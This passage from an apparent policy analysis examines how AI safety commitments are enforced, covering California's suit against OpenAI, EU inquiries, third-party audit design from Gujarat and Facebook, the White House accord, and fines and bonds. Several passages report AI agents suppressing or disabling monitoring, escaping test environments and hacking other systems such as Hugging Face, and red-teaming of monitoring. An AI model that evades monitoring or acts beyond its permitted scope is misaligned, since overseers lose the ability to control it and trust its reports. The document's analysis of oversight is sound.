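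Bonta's case also draws on OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that agents working internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Using such a report against the company that published it could discourage others from being as open. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, and a judgment on that basis would give companies a reason to publish more.

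#### Why the state used older laws

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's public nuisance law lets the state act against something that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air.

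Although the case caption doesn't list SB 53, the state could use a breach of it to prove its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a practice as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. The state could do this without seeking SB 53's own penalty.

The older laws have several advantages that probably explain the choice. Most importantly, SB 53 gives the state a penalty, while the two older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Bonta is asking for such an order. If the court grants it, the new safeguards would become legal duties that OpenAI couldn't revise on its own, and ignoring them could put it in contempt of court.

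The Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law also make some claims easier to prove than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a particular commitment in its official framework, and many of those commitments require only "appropriate" measures. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge any public assurance about safety that was likely to deceive people, and SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements doesn't apply. The nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise, because it concerns the danger OpenAI's testing created.

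The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million people who received a misleading statement, the penalty would be up to $5 billion. The state is also seeking restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

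The case may never establish what SB 53 requires. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the published framework. A judge could also find the testing dangerous without deciding whether OpenAI had followed its framework. That would leave open the question the Midas Project raised in February, when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) at the time that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law.

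A private group can't seek SB 53's penalty, but it can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it has lost money or property because of a company's conduct. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued under that law four days before Bonta sued. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants, and cites reports that several companies were investigating large numbers of events in which their models had acted without human control. Unlike the state's case, this one could produce an order that also applies to OpenAI's competitors, but the groups must first show that each company's conduct caused them such a loss.

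### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal investigation would not be a finding that either company had broken the law.

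Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development carried out before a company places a model on the market. On this view, a company could lose control of an unreleased model during a test and have no duty under the Act to report the incident.

But Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The two articles are compatible if the duties begin when a company releases a model and then cover how it continues to develop and test that model. This reading gives both articles some effect, while the broader reading of the exemption gives the word "development" little effect.

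The difference matters in the Hugging Face case because at least two models were involved. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, so if European customers could use it, the company would find it hard to argue that the model wasn't yet on the market. The more capable model was unreleased, and the exemption fits it much better. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it doesn't fit an unintended escape well.

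If the Act applies, its reporting rules are broader than California's. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI signed the Code, so the Commission could ask when the company learned of each breach and when it reported it.

The Commission may find it harder to impose a fine for the attack itself, which took place in July, shortly before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. The developers' duties already applied in July, and the Commission could also examine whether the same weaknesses continued after its powers began. For that, it would need to see how the test environments worked on particular dates, which a model report written before release may not record.

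## What makes an outside auditor reliable

An outside auditor can examine records that the public never sees, but in most industries the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor. New York's employers hire their own bias auditors, and Hong Kong's developers hire their own environmental checkers. An auditor that reports bad news risks losing the client. The best evidence of how much this risk distorts audits, and how to prevent it, comes from factories in western India.

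### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper, except that the factory chose and paid the auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

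Many of the factory audits studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) were too cheap to be genuine. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or roughly $200.

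Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a small profit.
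3. A separate technical team repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Repeating even one reading in five is a strong check on an auditor. If each visit has a 20% chance of a back-check and an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, there is an 89% chance that the technical team will repeat the readings from at least one of those visits.

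Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and they tended to report that a plant had only just complied. For particulates, the dust and soot from boilers, the auditors reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

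The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, puts the reduction at 28%. The exact size is uncertain because the average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

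Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator used its powers. It rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but when plants were over ten times the limit, it threatened to close them or had their power cut off more than 70% of the time. Accurate audits thus reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear how the regulator would respond to the results.

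The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each change separately would have left too few plants in each group to measure an effect. The changes also probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones even with a fixed fee. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings.

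The bonuses are a partial exception because they started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose sharply just as the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time.

Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed price. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

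### Facebook's privacy assessments

A wealthy company with a famous auditor can have similar problems. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled, and a binding order in 2012 required it to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the four firms that audit most of the world's large companies. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough in the two years to February 2017.

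During that period, Facebook already knew about one of the largest misuses of its users' data. An academic had built a personality quiz that collected information about tens of millions of people, most of whom had never used it but were friends of someone who had. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, and the public learned its scale in March 2018. The FTC later accused Facebook of failing to screen app developers properly and of enforcing its rules less strictly against developers that were valuable to it.

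PwC's assessment started from Facebook's description of its privacy programme and its management's statement that the programme worked. PwC tested some controls, but Facebook had defined them. The published version was heavily redacted, so outsiders couldn't tell how closely PwC had looked at app developers.

An assessor can accept management's assertions or test the controls itself. Suppose a company promises that its staff will review every app that collects unusual amounts of data. The assessor could read the policy and get a signed statement from the manager in charge, or it could pick 100 such apps from the company's records and check whether staff reviewed them. It might find that they reviewed only 60. But if the company has no control over what developers do with the data afterwards, testing its existing controls won't reveal the omission.

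In 2019, the FTC announced a second order that dealt with much of this. The assessor must now rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing rather than primarily on management's assertions, and Facebook may not mislead it. The assessor reports every quarter to an independent committee of the company's board, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook still pays the fee, so the order doesn't go as far as the Gujarat reform.

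In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Facebook, by then part of Meta. The FTC cited these findings when it proposed stricter terms, which Meta opposed. This suggests that assessors find more problems when they have a duty to test, although any firm assessing Facebook after such a scandal would probably have looked harder.

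### Compliance reviews for safety frameworks

EU law requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms, but outside reviews of safety frameworks are mostly voluntary. Homewood and colleagues designed a review that AI developers could commission to check whether they are following their own frameworks. They suggest three versions, which a company can combine.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
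|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| What do they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Also internal procedures and interviews with staff | Also daily operations, system logs and the models |
| What do they check? | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of specific controls |
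| What does the company publish? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected customers and officials | A summary, with details for selected customers and officials |
| What if the company fails? | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
| How often? | No schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

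Combining different types of firms helps because no single type has all the necessary skills. Accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never conducted a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025.

The list of controls addresses vague promises. A framework may require that a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough to use, stay accurate after release, but nobody can check that directly. Homewood and colleagues break the requirement into controls such as naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of these controls. This makes the review more precise, but the company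 may write the list itself, and a company that chooses easy controls will pass more easily.

The minimalist version would establish very little. A reviewer with only board minutes and organisation charts could confirm that a safety committee exists, but not that a filter was running on a given day. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such sources give limited assurance, and suggest this version mainly for companies that want to reduce costs and security risks.

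In all three versions the company chooses the reviewer and pays for the review. Homewood and colleagues recognise that reviewers want to keep large clients, and one of their remedies is to choose a firm that sells the company no other services, such as consulting. That removes one conflict of interest, but an auditor in Gujarat had reason to please a plant even if it sold the plant nothing but the audit. Homewood and colleagues also argue that a respected firm has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but that incentive wasn't enough to keep most reports honest.

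### How much an audit can establish

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; an external interface to the model and a few internal documents | Glaring failures | Practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
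| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; logs, internal decisions and interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting and departures from policy | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
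| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The first two levels differ in much the same way as Facebook's two orders. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads release checklists and decision records, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use.

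An audit's level affects whether it can show that a company followed through on its plan. An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful to know about the model, but it doesn't establish whether the company kept its promises. An AAL-2 audit might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for that model.

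Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, thought AAL-2 could become practical by the middle of the year, and didn't yet consider the two highest levels feasible. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. But they are open about how little the cheaper audits can prove, even though saying so could reduce that demand.

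Their proposal also deals more directly with payment. They want companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors, and they want people who move between a company and an auditor to wait before working on an audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. At lower levels the company may pay, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. They accept that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the company. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives, such as having insurers pay or a regulator collect a levy.

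The Gujarat experiment suggests paying auditors from a common fund sooner. This requires no new technology, whereas giving auditors full access to a company's models raises hard security problems. At the estimated price, AAL-2 audits of six companies would cost the fund about $6 million, a small sum for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators need developers' cooperation to examine future models, so they may avoid findings that would put their access at risk. Unlike a common fund, a legal right of access would solve this problem. So would a rule that an auditor must assume the worst if a company refuses, without good reason, to show it something.

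### What outside reviewers have examined so far

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. The best-documented outside reviews of AI companies have been narrower:

- METR commented on Anthropic's pilot report about the risk that two of its Claude models would sabotage human work. It saw test results, information about how people used the models, and descriptions of the safeguards.
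- OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. They recommended changes to the assessment and the mitigation process.
- METR used private statements from OpenAI about its future models in its risk analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
- A METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.
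- METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, within limits that OpenAI set.

None of these reviews tested whether a company had followed its whole safety framework, so they can't show how often companies comply. Brundage and colleagues explain that most outside work measures what a model can do and rarely verifies a company's individual claims, partly because those claims are too vague.

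The attack on Anthropic's monitoring is the clearest evidence that direct testing is worthwhile, because a reviewer who only read Anthropic's documents could have confirmed that the monitoring existed and still missed the vulnerabilities. Access alone isn't enough. In the OpenAI investigation, the agreed limits kept the investigators from examining how well the company's safeguards worked.

### The White House accord

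Outside audits of the largest US developers may soon become routine. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

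The accord had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed dates with the president's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
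| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

At their first meetings, the boards will probably discuss plans for an audit rather than its results. An auditor that starts on 31 December will have a month before the meeting, which is about enough for a short AAL-1 audit. It also can't test compliance with the minimum standards before then, because they are due on the day of the meeting. Stan notes that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

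The accord also lacks most of the features that improved audits in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Presumably the company |
| What does the auditor see? | Samples it takes itself, if it takes them | Samples it takes itself, some of which another team repeats | No minimum in the dated commitments |
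| Who gets the report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | No regulator in the dated commitments |
| Who publishes it? | Not a feature of the reform | Not a feature of the reform | No duty to publish in the dated commitments |

The accord looks like Gujarat's old system in how auditors are chosen and paid. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the administration's message to the companies as "police yourselves". That is slightly unfair, because an outside auditor is better than none and a board committee could ask difficult questions. But a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to read its policies and interview two managers.

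The Gujarat reform didn't involve publishing the audits, which suggests that publication may not be essential if a regulator reads the reports and acts on them. Under the accord, nobody outside the company clearly has that role, so publishing at least a summary matters more for AI audits. Without one, customers, journalists and legislators would have nothing to act on.

The task force could bring the accord closer to the Gujarat model without waiting for a new law. It could ask the six companies to pay equal shares into a fund. It could also keep a list of qualified auditors with no financial stake in any of the companies and assign each company an auditor by lot. A random draw would also make it harder for the government to favor or punish a company by sending it a friendly or hostile auditor.

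The main obstacle is that few people are qualified. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms competed for the work. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI, and many experts own shares in AI companies. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex industries each auditor might need to stay for more than a year, so the task force could make the draw every two or three years.

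Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a random sample of the first auditor's tests, would be easier to copy. The company would need to keep the same version of the model and the relevant logs. Back-checks would mostly catch careless or dishonest auditors, but not a company that showed both teams the same misleading records. Brundage and colleagues therefore reserve claims about deception for their higher levels.

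The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules based on it. If those rules are adopted, the terms of these first audits could matter for years, because companies will have signed contracts and will reasonably ask the government to accept their existing arrangements.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also learn from a company's employees, who know which records exist and which safeguards people ignore. In October 2026, three safety researchers lost their jobs at OpenAI in a dispute that involved contact with METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, reporting that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

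The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

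OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give a more specific reason for them.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't identified the information or the policy, and the researchers' account of their own conduct is incomplete. A company can have good reasons to enforce confidentiality even with a trusted evaluator. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An employee's permission to talk to METR might not cover every document. But a company that wanted to discourage frank conversations with an evaluator could also call the problem a confidentiality issue.

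The dismissals could make future audits less reliable even if OpenAI was justified. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement. The three researchers said that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. The researchers have an interest in saying so, but the concern is plausible. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the easiest response is to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

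OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without revealing personnel matters. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies offer private interviews and tell staff exactly what their legal obligations are and what they should share with reviewers. The company and the auditor could agree on these rules in writing before an audit starts, and name someone who can quickly decide whether a document should be shared when the rules leave doubt. That person shouldn't report to the managers whose work the auditor is examining. California's protection for staff who report dangers to the Attorney General doesn't clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator, so for now employees depend mostly on the company's own rules.

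## Penalties: size, likelihood and alternatives to fines

Accurate audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear the regulator's response. Under most of the laws on mitigation plans, the main penalty is a fine. A fine's effect depends on its size and on how likely an organisation thinks it is to have to pay.

### When a fine deters

Economists often assume that a company cares only about profit and breaks a rule whenever that is cheaper than following it. A fine deters such a company when

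*p* × *F* > *S*

where *p* is the probability that the regulator both detects the breach and imposes a fine, *F* is the size of the fine, and *S* is what the company saves by not complying.

Suppose a company can save $100,000 by skipping a safeguard, and the fine is $500,000. If the regulator detects half of all breaches and fines a quarter of the companies it catches, the probability of a fine, *p*, is 12.5%. The expected fine is then $62,500, which is less than the saving, so the company would skip the safeguard. The regulator could change that by raising the fine above $800,000, or by fining half of the companies it catches.

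Organisations also worry about their reputation. Shimshack and Ward (2005) point out in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* that a fine can bring bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator, so it may harm an organisation more than the payment alone would.

Personal liability matters because a manager who would risk the company's money may not risk prison. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), managers convicted of US environmental crimes in fiscal year 2011 received prison sentences totalling 89 years. WilmerHale notes that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has also been willing to hold individuals liable, though not specifically over hiring software.

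The formula works less well for mistakes, because it assumes the organisation knows it is breaking a rule. Nobody at OpenAI is likely to have considered a fine when the company failed to act properly on the security alert of 27 June. But the prospect of a large fine can still persuade a company to spend more on preventing mistakes.

Some organisations comply with rules even when breaking them would be profitable, perhaps because their staff think the rules are right. Shimshack concludes in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* that deterrence is important but can't fully explain how companies behave.

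### Expected fines in New York, California and the EU

New York City's law on hiring software sets fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022). The probability of detection is harder to estimate. The State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations where the city had found one. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city detected about 6% of them.

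Suppose the city reviews every employer the law covers and fines every violation it detects. The expected fine then depends on how the city counts violations. *NYC Local Law 144* makes each day of unlawful use a separate violation, so the fines over 250 working days would add up to $373,725, and the expected fine would be $373,725 ÷ 17, or about $22,000. If the city instead counted a whole year without an audit as one violation, the expected fine would be $375 ÷ 17, or about $22.

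If an audit costs $10,000 (an invented figure), only the daily count would deter a profit-seeking employer, rather than the single count. Even then, it would stop doing so if the city reviewed fewer than about 45% of covered employers, which seems likely for an agency that mostly waited for complaints. The 6% rate is also uncertain, because it covers only employers that had published something and predates the department's extra staff and money.

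California's penalty for breaking a safety framework is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* has no rule for counting violations. A lab that skips a promised test and releases the model anyway might have committed one violation, or one for each day the model was available. Other California laws give courts more guidance. Under *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22678*, a social media company can owe up to $15,000 "per violation per day". *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*, which also has a million-dollar penalty, lists factors for the court to consider, including the number of violations and how long they lasted.

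The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1 million every 13 minutes. Revenue isn't profit, but a lab of this size could easily gain more than $1 million by launching a model early.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. If the same lab took in $40 billion a year, the 3% maximum would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

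The table shows how likely a fine would have to be to deter a profit-seeking organisation. It assumes that an employer saves $10,000 by skipping an audit, and that a lab saves $8 million by skipping a test, which it then completes 30 days after launch. Both savings figures are invented. The table also assumes that California and the EU impose the maximum fine.

| Law | Violations counted | Total fine | Probability needed |
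|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | One | $375 | No probability is enough |
| New York City | One for each of 250 days | $373,725 | 2.7% |
| California | One | $1 million | No probability is enough |
| California | One for each of 30 days | $30 million | 27% |
| EU | One | $1.2 billion | 0.7% |

A 27% chance of the maximum fine would be high for California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The EU's fine looks far more powerful, but the European Commission may never impose the maximum. If it imposed a tenth of that amount, the required probability would rise to about 7%.

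California could count each day of a breach as a separate violation, which would strengthen its law without raising the maximum penalty. Companies would also know in advance what a breach might cost.

### How one fine affected other paper mills

Large US paper mills must report their water pollution every month, which lets researchers see violations that no inspector witnessed. Shimshack and Ward studied 217 mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills broke their limits for two common pollutants 423 times, and regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

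In the year after a mill was fined, violations across the state were about two-thirds lower than they would otherwise have been. The other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, because each mill could see that the regulator was prepared to impose fines. Reputation alone reduced violations by 64% in the first year and 27% in the second. The first-year reduction varied between states, from 31% to 75%.

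These are large effects for such small penalties. The fines averaged about $2,700 across all 423 violations. But a mill doesn't know the probability of a fine and has to estimate it from what the regulator does. Suppose a mill saves $10,000 by exceeding its limit for a month. If it thinks the chance of a $48,000 fine is 5%, its expected fine is $2,400, so it pollutes. When the regulator fines a neighbouring mill, the first mill raises its estimate to 25%. Its expected fine is now $12,000, so it complies.

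Whether a fine was imposed mattered more than its size. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by a further 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7%. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore do better to bring more cases than to seek a record fine in one. However, *Certainty of Punishment* cites both empirical studies in which the probability of punishment had more effect than its severity and laboratory experiments that found the opposite.

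The 44 formal notices and orders issued without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills, but with so few, the study could have missed a small effect. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine did. Regulators still need inspections to check the mills' own reports.

The study's main weakness is that regulators didn't choose whom to fine at random. If they tended to impose fines after unusually bad years, violations might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for differences between mills, the state of the industry and trends over time, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. Mills that feared a fine could also have under-reported their pollution. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this when they compared reports from months with and without an inspector present, and false reporting could lead to prison.

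The wider literature supports the direction of the result, but the two-thirds figure comes from one industry. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews the empirical studies and finds that enforcement reduces later violations, both at the plant it targets and at other plants, and reduces total emissions.

### Whether AI labs would respond the same way

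Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies are large enough for California's main duties to apply. Shimshack and Ward left out states with fewer than four large mills, partly to study how mills affect one another. The AI industry is therefore small compared with the states in their sample, but probably not too small for a fine on one company to influence the rest. Having so few labs might even help, because all of them would hear about the fine quickly.

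A more serious difference is that AI labs' breaches are much harder to see. A mill's permit sets a numerical limit on pollution, and the mill reports against it every month. Regulators already knew about the violations, so a fine mainly showed other mills that regulators would act on them. A lab that sees a competitor fined may decide that California is willing to punish breaches but still expect nobody to discover its own.

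Safety frameworks also differ from one another more than pollution permits do. If California fined one lab for exceeding a numerical threshold, a lab that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards would learn little about its own risk of being fined. A lab may also gain more from a violation than a paper mill does, because releasing a model before a competitor can win customers who never switch back.

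A first fine would probably make other labs more careful about their clearest duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident on time, but there is little reason to expect violations to fall by two-thirds. California's suit against OpenAI is a poor test of this effect. It cites older laws, so other labs may learn little from it about how readily the state will use SB 53's penalty.

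### Sanctions that don't depend on the size of a fine

A fine is often the smallest cost a company faces in an enforcement case. According to The Regulatory Review, US environmental enforcement in fiscal year 2011 led to $168 million in fines, but it also required companies to invest about $19 billion in controlling their pollution. Orders that impose substantial costs can therefore matter far more than fines, although the notices and orders sent to paper mills had no detectable effect.

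#### Refusing or suspending permission

Suspending permission forces an organisation to stop until it has carried out the missing measure. The cost grows every day, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate how much the organisation saved by skipping the measure. For a lab with revenue of $10 billion a quarter, a week without sales would cost about $770 million in revenue.

Withdrawing a product harms the people who rely on it, such as the teachers in Helsingør who lost Google Workspace. A popular AI model could have millions of users, including hospitals and other software companies, so a threat to withdraw it might not be credible. Refusing permission before launch is easier because nobody depends on the model yet. After launch, a regulator could limit the harm by suspending only the relevant feature, such as the model's ability to act without supervision.

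Regulators use this power unevenly. Gujarat's regulator mostly reserved it for the most polluting industrial plants, while the US Army Corps of Engineers suspended a wetland bank's credit sales because of invasive plants. The European Commission has been able to restrict AI models only since August 2026.

#### Money posted in advance

A mining company can promise to restore the land and then go bankrupt before doing it. To reduce this risk, regulators can require a reclamation bond before digging starts. The company deposits money, or a bank or insurer guarantees it, and the regulator releases the bond as the company completes the restoration. If the company abandons the site, the regulator uses the money to restore the land.

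A bond also shifts the burden of proof to the company. To get its money back, the company must show that it kept its promise, whereas a regulator must discover that the company broke its promise before it can impose a fine.

This works only if the bond is large enough. If restoration costs $10 million and the bond is $6 million, a company that cares only about profit will abandon the site and save $4 million, leaving taxpayers to pay the difference. Something like this happened at the Summitville gold mine in Colorado, whose operator went bankrupt in 1992 and left a cleanup that cost many times the value of the bond. Summitville was an extreme case, but federal auditors have found mines on public land whose bonds wouldn't cover the estimated cleanup cost.

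Bonds are routine in US mining, and federal law has required them for coal mines since 1977. The 2008 rule on wetlands also generally requires financial assurances for replacement projects. However, a small company may struggle to raise the deposit for a bond, even if it would have done the work without one.

None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU requires a bond. A bond could work for a measure with a known price and a clear endpoint, such as an outside audit due within six months of a model's release. The developer would deposit the cost of the audit, and if it missed the deadline, the regulator would use the deposit to commission one. A bond would work less well for a catastrophic risk, because nobody can estimate the damage reliably and few companies could deposit enough to cover it.

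#### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete data they obtained or used improperly and the models they built with it. A company that had to delete only the data could keep most of the benefit.

The closest case to a broken mitigation promise involves Everalbum, a photo storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but then kept the photos. It had also used some users' photos to develop facial recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. It paid no fine, so deleting the models was a large part of the sanction.

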